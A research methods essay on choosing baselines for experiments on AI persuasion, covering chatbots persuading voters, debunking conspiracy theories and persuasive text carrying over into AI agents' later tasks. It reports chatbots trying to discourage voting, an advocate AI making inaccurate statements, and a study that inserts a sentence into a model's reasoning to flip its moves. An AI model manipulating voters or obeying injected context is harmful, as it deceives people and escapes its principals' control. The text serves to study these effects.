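- change after arguments for = G + P
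- change after arguments against = G − Q
- difference = P + Q.

G cancels out, so researchers can do this calculation without a neutral conversation. In the feminism study, the apparent effect of each stance depended on the baseline, but the gap between the two stances was 1.34 points with either baseline.

The disadvantage is that the gap doesn't show how much each side contributed. The table gives three invented cases, all with a gap of 6 points.

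| Case | G | P | Q | After arguments for | After a neutral conversation | After arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides persuade | 0 | 3 | 3 | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Only the arguments for persuade | 0 | 6 | 0 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides persuade, and any conversation raises agreement | 3 | 3 | 3 | +6 | +3 | 0 |

The last two cases look identical in the persuaded groups, so even the before-and-after changes can't tell them apart. Only the neutral group differs.

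The gap also differs from the effect of one persuasive conversation compared with none, which is P plus whatever part of G comes from having the conversation. In the first case, that effect is 3 points, half the gap. The distinction matters when comparing chatbots with television advertisements, because an advertisement's effect is usually the difference between people who saw it and people who didn't.

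A larger gap makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose individual opinion changes have a standard deviation of 15 points and each side moves opinions 3 points in its own direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference between one side and a neutral baseline, a study would need about 390 people per group. It would need only about 100 per group to detect the 6-point gap between the two sides.

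G cancels only if participants are randomly assigned to the side they hear. In the study by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5 instead chose its side based on each participant's first rating, so regression to the mean moved ratings in the same direction as its arguments and would add to the gap.

With random assignment, many participants hear arguments for something they already believe. A supporter of a policy hears agreement in one conversation and contradiction in the other. If contradiction itself affects the outcome, for instance by making people answer carelessly, that effect won't cancel among supporters. It will cancel in the whole sample only if there are about as many supporters as opponents and both groups react to contradiction in the same way.

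Other biases follow the direction of the argument and therefore become part of P and Q. Someone who wants to please the researcher may agree more after hearing arguments for a claim and less after hearing arguments against it. The words "personal responsibility" in a model's context could make one answer more likely, and "government mandates" the other. Comparing opposite sides removes the influence of vocabulary that both arguments use, but not this kind of context leakage.

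### Voters and rival candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used this design in three national elections. They randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates: Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the United States, Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100. In another experiment, an AI argued for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

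According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Both groups therefore had reason to expect an attempt at persuasion, which would not be true of a placebo group that chatted about pets.

The journal's peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* lists 2,306 participants in the American election experiment and 501 in the Massachusetts one. One referee summarized the results as a shift of about 3 points in candidate preference and 10 to 23 points in support for the ballot measure, depending on the subgroup. About 34% of the immediate effect on candidate preference remained after 41 days. The two groups being compared lived through the same campaign, so comparing them should largely cancel the effect of campaign news, unlike a before-and-after comparison of one group.

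The abstract of *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* describes assigning participants in the election experiments to an AI that advocated for one of the top two candidates, and mentions no neutral group. The analyses of voting in all three countries compare the opposing groups, or compare a group's answers before and after the conversation. The referees likewise describe two AIs in the Massachusetts experiment, one supporting the measure and one opposing it.

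In the Canadian and Polish experiments, the condition that Lin and colleagues call the baseline was persuasion with the standard instructions, not a control conversation. The other conditions changed those instructions, for example by forbidding the AI to use facts.

None of the referees asked for a neutral conversation. One listed random assignment and the before-and-after measurements among the study's strengths. The referees asked about participants who dropped out, corrections for multiple tests, and which strategies caused the persuasion. On the last point, the team cited the Canadian and Polish experiments, which it had added during the revision.

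Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often they chose a candidate when the AI supported that candidate.

| Candidate | Difference from the group whose AI supported the rival | Change from participants' own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Trump | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Carney | 8.4 | 5.0 |
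| Poilievre | 9.8 | 7.2 |

In Poland, the groups differed by 9.5 points for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Nawrocki. The first column estimates P + Q and the second G + P. The gap between groups is 1.4 to 1.7 times as large as the change within one group, so treating the gap as the effect of a single conversation would probably overestimate that effect.

The design is well suited to comparing persuasion strategies. When the AI had to avoid facts and evidence, the gap for Poilievre was 6.9 points smaller. These conversations relied more on storytelling, but any effect of storytelling itself on how people answer would occur with both candidates' advocates and cancel out, so it can't explain the smaller gap. For the other vote choices in Canada and Poland, forbidding facts made no significant difference, although it weakened persuasion on the 0-100 preference scale in both countries.

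### Which side moved

In the American experiment, the AI also tried to persuade its candidate's supporters to vote and the rival's supporters not to. The table gives the average change in participants' stated likelihood of voting, on a 0-100 scale.

| Participants | After encouragement | After discouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | +2.6 | +0.2 |
| Harris supporters | +2.4 | +0.4 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the AI mobilized supporters of the candidate it promoted and had no significant effect on the opponent's supporters. They take zero change as the baseline, but talking about an election might make people more inclined to vote, whatever the chatbot says. If any such conversation raised the likelihood of voting by 1.4 points, encouragement would have added about 1.2 points among Trump supporters and discouragement would have subtracted about 1.2. Among Harris supporters,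 each effect would have been about 1.0 point. The chatbots would then have been as good at discouraging people from voting as at encouraging them. A neutral conversation about the election could have tested this.

The Canadian results show how comparing groups can correct a misleading before-and-after result. After a conversation with the pro-Carney AI, Carney supporters who had put their likelihood of voting below 100% raised it by 5.4 points, while those who had put it at 100% lowered it by 1.2 points. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. When Lin and colleagues compared all Carney supporters across the two groups, the pro-Carney AI had raised the likelihood of voting by only 0.45 points (95% interval −1.75 to 2.65). Some of the 5.4-point rise may still be real, because there was weak evidence that the effect was larger among people who had been less certain to vote (p = 0.057).

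It is harder to tell which side's AI was more persuasive. Someone might compare how far each AI moved people in its own direction, but the result would be

(G + P) − (Q − G) = P − Q + 2G.

G now counts twice instead of cancelling, which could distort a comparison the team makes in the peer-review file. The pro-Trump AI made more inaccurate statements than the pro-Harris AI but was no more persuasive, which the team takes as a sign that dishonesty may add little to persuasion. If the conversation itself moved people half a point towards Harris, the pro-Harris AI would look a full point more persuasive than an equally effective pro-Trump AI. That is a large error when the overall shift is about 3 points. The team also acknowledges that it didn't assign accuracy at random, so the two AIs may have differed in persuasiveness for other reasons.

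Regression to the mean could also contribute to the finding that the AIs moved their candidate's opponents more than its supporters. Suppose regression moves Harris supporters 1 point towards Trump, and each AI moves them 2 points towards its candidate. The pro-Trump AI will seem to move them 3 points and the pro-Harris AI only 1. Supporters near the end of the scale also have little room to move further towards their candidate. The finding therefore doesn't show that people are more receptive to arguments they disagree with.

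### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

The debunking trials by Costello and colleagues compared arguments against a conspiracy theory with an unrelated chat. In an opposite-direction version, the AI would argue for the theory with half of the participants and against it with the other half. The difference between the groups would show how far an AI can steer belief in either direction. Because both groups would discuss the theory, the difference would not include the effect of merely revisiting it.

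Such a trial would need different participants, preferably people who rate their belief near 50 out of 100. People who start at 81 can move up by at most 19 points but down by as many as 81, so the two sides wouldn't have the same chance to persuade them.

A trial like this could also compare how well AI spreads false beliefs with how well it corrects them, but G would then count twice. Suppose any conversation raised belief in the discussed theory by 1.64 points, the amount by which belief in other theories rose in one of the placebo groups. Promoting the theory would then look about 3.3 points more effective relative to debunking than it was. Researchers would need a neutral or placebo group to correct this.

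Reversing the direction would also change how the AI argues, because an AI arguing for a false theory has to mislead people or rely on vague suspicions, while one arguing against it can use accurate evidence. An instruction to be truthful would therefore restrict the AI arguing for the theory much more. Researchers would also have to correct any false beliefs they had created, which would prevent them from measuring how long those beliefs last. Lin and colleagues faced a similar constraint and told participants the study's purpose before the election to avoid influencing real votes.

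### A stance written into the prompt

Researchers can assign opposite stances to a language model without persuading it. Jeong and colleagues did this by placing a short text before a web research task. One version told the agent that it believed a claim, and another told it that it had encountered the claim but did not believe it. Both told the agent to act in line with that stance during the task. A neutral version told the agent that it had encountered the claim and formed no belief about it, and instructed it to proceed normally. The table gives the averages for 250 runs of each version.

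| Average per run | Belief | Disbelief | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 3.18 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| Different pages visited | 4.38 | 5.24 | 5.27 |
| Different websites visited | 1.74 | 1.76 | 1.86 |

Agents told that they believed the claim made 1.24 fewer searches than agents told that they didn't (95% interval 0.47 to 2.02 fewer). With only these two groups, Jeong and colleagues couldn't have known whether belief reduced searching or disbelief increased it. The neutral group suggests that belief reduced it, because only the belief group differed much from neutral.

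The paper doesn't report a test of belief against neutral. Judging from the variation it reports, the 95% interval for that difference would be roughly 0.3 to 2.0 fewer searches. For disbelief against neutral, the interval would be about 0.9 fewer to 1.0 more, so a moderate effect of disbelief in either direction is still possible.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that the reduction comes from acting on the stated belief and isn't a general effect of giving an agent a stance. But an agent can disbelieve a claim without believing its opposite. For example, it can reject the claim that individuals are responsible for their online privacy without thinking that governments should do more. The disbelief and neutral texts also both say that the agent encountered the claim and didn't come to believe it, and this similarity could explain why their results were so close. A better test would use the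 same wording to tell half of the agents that they believe a claim and the other half that they believe its opposite.

The neutral text itself affected how much agents searched. Agents with no added text made 2.51 searches on average, 1.84 fewer than agents with the neutral text. All three groups with added text searched more than agents without it, and the increase was smallest in the belief group. So telling an agent it hasn't accepted a claim may make it search more, and belief may have little effect.

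The test is also only indirect evidence about persuasion, because the text included an instruction for the agent to let its stance influence the next task. In the team's experiments with persuasive conversations, agents received no such instruction and searched more after persuasion than after a neutral conversation.

### One sentence in a model's reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested opposite suggestions with a neutral control. They had gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, navigate a small grid drawn in text to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model reasoned in writing and then chose left, right, up or down.

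The team interrupted this reasoning at 240 points and added one sentence as if the model had written it. The sentence said that the model's second choice was the correct move, said that its current first choice was correct, or named no move. The team then calculated how likely the model was to choose each move if it had to answer immediately.

The sentence supporting the second choice usually changed the preferred move. The table covers the 201 cases in which the model eventually made a move other than the second choice, grouped by how likely that move was before the team added the sentence.

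| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

The sentence supporting the current first choice raised that move's average probability from 75.7% to 98.9%. The largest possible increase was 24.3 percentage points, while a sentence against the first choice could have lowered the probability by up to 75.7 points. If the two sentences were equally forceful, most of the difference between the resulting probabilities would therefore come from the opposing one.

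The neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 23 of 240 cases (9.6%). The added text caused these changes, not random sampling, because the researchers compared the model's calculated probabilities for the four moves instead of letting it pick one at random. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the opposing sentence worked mainly through its meaning, and the difference between 9.6% and the rates in the table supports this. But in a study of small carryover effects, a neutral sentence that changes about one action in ten could have a larger effect than persuasion.

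A neutral sentence may also have an effect because the model has not yet settled on a move. Even without added text, the preferred move changed between consecutive measurements 13.3% of the time early in the reasoning and 1.9% of the time near the end. Researchers who add neutral text to an agent's context should therefore add it at the same point as the persuasive text, because the same sentence could have a larger effect earlier in the task.

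In another experiment, the team gave the model the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another. The move that fitted the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the move the model had originally made on that grid. This is strong context leakage, because the borrowed text described a different situation. However, the text in both experiments concerned the model's next move, so the results don't show that text about an unrelated topic would have a similar effect.

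### When opposite stances can reveal carryover

To test carryover with this design, researchers need a later outcome that the two stances should affect differently. In the Massachusetts experiment, for example, Lin and colleagues also measured attitudes towards legalizing drugs in general. People persuaded to support the psychedelics measure might become more favorable to legalization, and people persuaded to oppose it less favorable. One referee pointed out that the estimate for strong supporters of the measure had a wide interval that included zero, so the evidence for that group is inconclusive.

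Pairing the privacy arguments with the task about quitting smoking could provide a similar test, because both involve self-reliance. If the stance affects the agent's wider outlook, the agent should devote a smaller share of its searches to support programs after the argument for individual responsibility than after the argument for government action.

The diabetes summary is less suitable. Suppose the agent consults eight sources after the argument for individual responsibility and ten after the argument for government action. Someone could say that the first stance made it less thorough in helping others, but could explain the reverse result by saying that a belief in responsibility made it work harder. Because either result fits a plausible story, neither is good evidence that the stance caused the difference. One argument might have contained a word that prompted more searching.

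A gap of zero would also be ambiguous, because any general effect of persuasion on the agent's work is part of G and cancels out, as it does when the control is persuasion on an irrelevant topic.

Unpredicted differences are even harder to interpret when a study measures many outcomes. Jeong and colleagues recorded seven measures of web research, including searches, pages and time spent. If there were no real effect on any of seven independent measures, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one differed significantly at the 5% level. The risk is lower when the measures are related, as these are, but researchers should still choose the outcome and predict the direction before running the agents. They could then repeat the test with other topics that involve the same value, such as individual responsibility for saving for retirement. If the stance causes the difference, it should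 stay in the predicted direction when the topic and its vocabulary change.

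## Using several baselines in one study

Comparing opposite sides cancels the general effects of a conversation, so it can't show how large those effects were. Each of the other baselines also has a limitation, so a study may need more than one. The table shows what researchers can rule out by comparing persuasion with each baseline, if they randomly assign people or runs and match the conversations in length. "Over-corrects" means that subtracting the baseline may also remove part of the effect under study.

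| Baseline | Noise, regression to the mean, repeated questions | Time, length and chatting | The topic and its vocabulary | Being argued with and giving in | Words that only one side uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | Removes | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Placebo conversation | Removes | Removes | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Same-topic neutral conversation | Removes | Removes | Removes, but over-corrects if the conversation also persuades | Leaves | Leaves |
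| Irrelevant-topic persuasion | Removes | Removes | Leaves | Removes, but over-corrects if the study is about carryover | Leaves |
| Opposite-direction persuasion | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes, but over-corrects if the study is about carryover | Leaves |

To deal with words that only one side uses, researchers have to vary the wording and the topic of the persuasion itself.

### An invented example

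Suppose researchers want to know whether arguments for online privacy make an agent more likely to protect its users' privacy later, for instance by choosing an app that doesn't share their data. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Earlier conversation | Runs with the privacy-protecting choice | Shortfall from persuasion for privacy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 18 |
| Placebo | 46% | 12 |
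| Neutral, about privacy | 49% | 9 |
| Persuasion about university tenure | 50% | 8 |
| Persuasion against privacy | 45% | 13 |
| Persuasion for privacy | 58% | – |

The 18-point difference from no conversation supports the claim that this conversation as a whole changes what the agent does. That may be all a company needs to know before it lets strangers talk to its agent. But a third of the difference also appears after a placebo conversation, so it would be wrong to credit all 18 points to persuasion.

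The result was 9 points higher than with neutral talk, so the topic alone can't explain it. It was also 8 points higher than with the tenure argument, so being argued with can't explain it alone either. The two directions differed by 13 points, which supports the claim that the side the persuader takes matters.

The group that heard arguments against privacy shows that a single baseline can mislead. Its agents protected privacy more often than agents with no conversation (45% against 40%), so a researcher comparing only those two groups would conclude that the arguments had backfired. Compared with neutral talk about privacy, however, the arguments lowered the rate by 4 points. Real results can also reverse when the baseline changes. When Jeong and colleagues gave agents coding tasks instead of web research, persuaded agents spent 26 seconds less on coding than agents after a neutral conversation,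 but 4 seconds more than agents with no conversation.

The 8 points include any effect of the topic, and the 9 points include any effect of being argued with, so neither figure measures the effect of the privacy arguments alone. Researchers can separate these effects by arranging four of the conditions in a square.

| | Not argued with | Argued with |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 46% | 50% |
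| Privacy | 49% | 58% |

Talking about privacy adds 3 points when nobody argues, and an argument about tenure adds 4. If these effects simply add up, an agent that experiences both should choose the privacy-protecting option in 53% of runs. The actual figure is 58%, which leaves 5 points for the content of the privacy arguments:

58 − 49 − 50 + 46 = 5.

Choosing a private app is close to what the privacy arguments were about, so most of these differences aren't persuasion carryover. The clearest carryover in the example is the 4-point increase over the placebo after persuasion about tenure.

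### What a stricter baseline costs

A stricter baseline usually leaves a smaller difference to detect. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of runs each condition needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two conditions. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting 40% against 58% takes about 118 runs per condition, while detecting 50% against 58% takes about 605. The difference is less than half as large, and because the formula squares it, the study needs about five times as many runs.

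This calculation treats every run as independent. Runs that begin with the same conversation script aren't, because one script may happen to contain a strong example or an odd phrase that affects all of them. If researchers use each script for m runs, and the outcomes of runs with the same script have a correlation of ρ, they need to multiply the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 10 runs per script and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. When the average rate is near 50%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the rates for individual scripts have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

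| Persuasion for privacy compared with | Runs per condition, a new script each time | Runs per condition, 10 per script |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 118 | 224 |
| Persuasion against privacy | 228 | 433 |
| Placebo | 268 | 510 |
| Neutral talk about privacy | 478 | 909 |
| Persuasion about tenure | 605 | 1,150 |

The no-conversation group has no scripts, so 224 is somewhat too high for that comparison.

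As with placebo topics, running the same few scripts more often can't make up for having too few of them. If runs of the same script have a correlation of 0.1, ten scripts are never worth more than 100 independent runs, even if researchers run each one a thousand times. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes this point about brain imaging. Most researchers would question a study that compared five very different people with five others, yet many accept equally small sets of stimuli, such as pictures or texts.

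*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends treating both the participants and the stimuli as samples, and demonstrates substantial bias in analyses that ignore either. The method it proposes is a mixed model, a regression in which each participant and each stimulus can shift the outcome by its own random amount. For the privacy example, a simple version would be

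log-odds of the privacy-protecting choice = a + b × persuaded + script + task,

where b is the effect of persuasion, and "script" and "task" are the random shifts.

Tasks need this treatment even if every condition uses the same ones. A task on which agents nearly always protect privacy raises the rate in every condition, so its effect cancels out when conditions are compared. But persuasion may also have a larger effect on some tasks than on others. Jeong and colleagues ran each of their five web tasks 210 times, choosing to vary the claim and the persuasion tactic within a task rather than add more tasks. If the true effect varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 6 points, an average over five tasks would still have a standard error of about 2.7 points as an estimate for tasks in general. Letting b vary by task in the model would include this error in the confidence interval.

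Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten stimuli can be more than enough in many situations, contrary to the view that experiments need large samples of them. He says researchers should choose stimuli to make sure that an effect has the cause they think it has. He reanalysed a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing when it was intentional. On average they did, but nearly half of the 20 pairs of stories showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, and Simonsohn suspects that respondents wanted to get him help, not to see him punished. A mixed model would have included this story in the average without revealing the problem, so he recommends plotting the result for each stimulus.

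Researchers who test language models can follow both recommendations, because another model can write hundreds of scripts cheaply. Using a new script for every run gives the most precise average but makes it impossible to tell which scripts are unusual. A reasonable compromise is to write many scripts on each of several topics and plot the results by topic. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the article on which Simonsohn's post is based, also proposes dividing possible stimuli into categories and sampling from each with a reproducible procedure. That would make it harder for researchers to pick topics that suit their hypothesis.

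### Choosing the main contrast in advance

Using several baselines raises the risk of a false positive, just as measuring several outcomes does. With five baselines and groups of equal size, there is about an 18% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level even if persuasion has the same outcome as every baseline.

Researchers who choose the main contrast after seeing the results can report the 18 points from the easiest comparison alongside a claim that only the hardest one supports, even when all the differences are real. To prevent this, they should write down the main contrast, the outcome and the claim before the first run. They can still report the other contrasts as secondary. To test several formally, they can fix the order in advance and stop at the first result that isn't significant. Each test can then use the full 5% level while the overall risk of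 a false positive stays at 5%.

The choice of a main contrast also affects how researchers should divide their runs. When they compare several groups with one shared group, the shared group should be larger, because any error in its average affects every comparison. With k other groups, the shared group should be about √k times the size of each. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues planned to compare seven variations with the standard debunking conversation, so the best ratio was about 2.6. They gave the standard group 333 participants and the others between 127 and 164, which made the actual ratios 2.0 to 2.6.

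Fixing the contrast in advance also guards against the common error of inferring that two conditions differ because only one differs significantly from the baseline. Suppose researchers have 118 runs per condition and observe the rates in the example. Persuasion for privacy differs significantly from no conversation (p = 0.005), while persuasion about tenure doesn't (p = 0.12). The direct comparison between the two kinds of persuasion gives a difference of 8 points with a 95% interval from −5 to 21, so the researchers can't conclude that the arguments differ in effect, let alone that only the privacy arguments work.

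### Showing that a control does nothing

The same shortcut can make a control conversation seem to have no effect. With 118 runs in each group, the placebo's 6-point difference from no conversation has a 95% interval from about −7 to 19 points. The difference isn't significant, but the interval includes 18 points, which is the full effect of persuasion in this example.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, report that this mistake is still widespread across the sciences.

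An equivalence test can show that an effect is probably too small to matter, although no test can show that it is exactly zero. Researchers first choose bounds, such as −5 and +5 points, within which they would consider a difference negligible. They then use one one-sided test to check whether the difference is above the lower bound and another to check whether it is below the upper bound. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds.

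Tomek and colleagues illustrate this with heart rates and equivalence bounds of ±3 beats per minute. In a small sample, the difference between two groups was neither significant nor equivalent, so the data were inconclusive. With many measurements, the test could establish equivalence. A difference can even be both significant and equivalent if a large study detects a real effect that is too small to matter.

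The bounds should depend on what the researchers want to rule out. Tomek and colleagues describe a drug that halves a muscle's force, possibly by making the muscle more acidic. If acidity would have to increase by 0.3 pH units to explain the loss, researchers could set the bounds at ±0.1. Similarly, a placebo effect of less than 5 points could explain only a small part of an 18-point result, so ±5 points would be sensible here.

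When researchers have no such guide, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to test. This would be a bad way to show that a control is inert. With 118 runs per condition, the equivalence bounds would be about ±19 points, so a placebo that produced the entire 18-point effect would count as equivalent to no conversation.

Narrow equivalence bounds require large samples. When an outcome occurs in about half of runs, its standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, so bounds of ±5 points equal ±0.1 standard deviations. According to Lakens's table, a test with those bounds needs 1,713 runs per group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence, even if the true difference is zero. Bounds of ±10 points need 429 runs per group. In the invented example, the true difference is 6 points, so a test with bounds of ±5 points would correctly fail to establish equivalence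 at least 95% of the time.

Researchers can also use Bayesian methods, as Costello and colleagues did for the variations that made no detectable difference. For the group in which the AI only informed people, the data were about nine times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. This ratio depends on how large a difference the researchers considered plausible beforehand. For each variation except the one without facts, the team also calculated a probability of at least 97% that it kept at least half of the standard effect. This claim is weaker than equivalence, but their sample could support it.

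A small average effect may hide large effects in opposite directions. Simonsohn discusses a study in which students chose partners from photographs. On average, a partner's pose made almost no difference to how often students chose Black partners (23% against 22%). But they chose one Black partner 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% in an open one. Similarly, a chat about pets might make an agent more careful and a chat about sports less careful, and a pool of both would then pass an equivalence test.

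A placebo conversation can work as a baseline even if it has some effect of its own. Researchers need an equivalence test only if they want to claim that chatting has no effect, or to justify leaving out the no-conversation group in later studies.

### A small design and a fuller one

Researchers with a small budget should pick one claim and the two groups that test it. If they expect opposite stances to push the outcome in opposite directions, as in the privacy example, they can compare persuasion for privacy with persuasion against it. This takes 228 runs per group, each with a new script. Persuaded agents in Jeong and colleagues' web tasks averaged 96 seconds per run, so all 456 runs would take about 12 hours of browsing. The experiment could support the claim that the persuader's side affects the agent's later privacy choices, but not that arguments for privacy lead the agent to make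 more private choices than usual.

When the stances don't predict a direction of carryover, as with the diabetes summary, the study should compare runs that follow persuasion on several unrelated topics with runs that follow placebo conversations of the same length. With about 270 runs in each group, it could detect a 12-percentage-point difference in an outcome that occurs about half the time, such as whether the agent opens more than five sources. A difference would support the claim that persuasion about something else changes how the agent works, but it wouldn't show whether the agent has to change its stance for this to happen.

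A fuller study would include all six conditions, with 118 runs for the no-conversation group and 605 for each of the others, or 3,143 in total. The main analysis would compare persuasion for privacy with irrelevant-topic persuasion, and the main secondary analysis would compare it with neutral talk about privacy. If both differences were significant, neither the topic nor being argued with could explain the result alone. The two together still might, because the 5 points left for the privacy arguments would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Detecting those 5 points reliably would take about 3,100 runs in each of the four conditions in the square.

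Researchers can also use the same scripts to test for carryover by running each one again before a task unrelated to privacy or tenure. All three kinds of persuasion are irrelevant to that task, so researchers can combine those groups and compare their 1,815 runs with the 1,210 from the placebo and neutral groups. For an outcome that occurs in about half of runs, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting carryover of about 5 percentage points.
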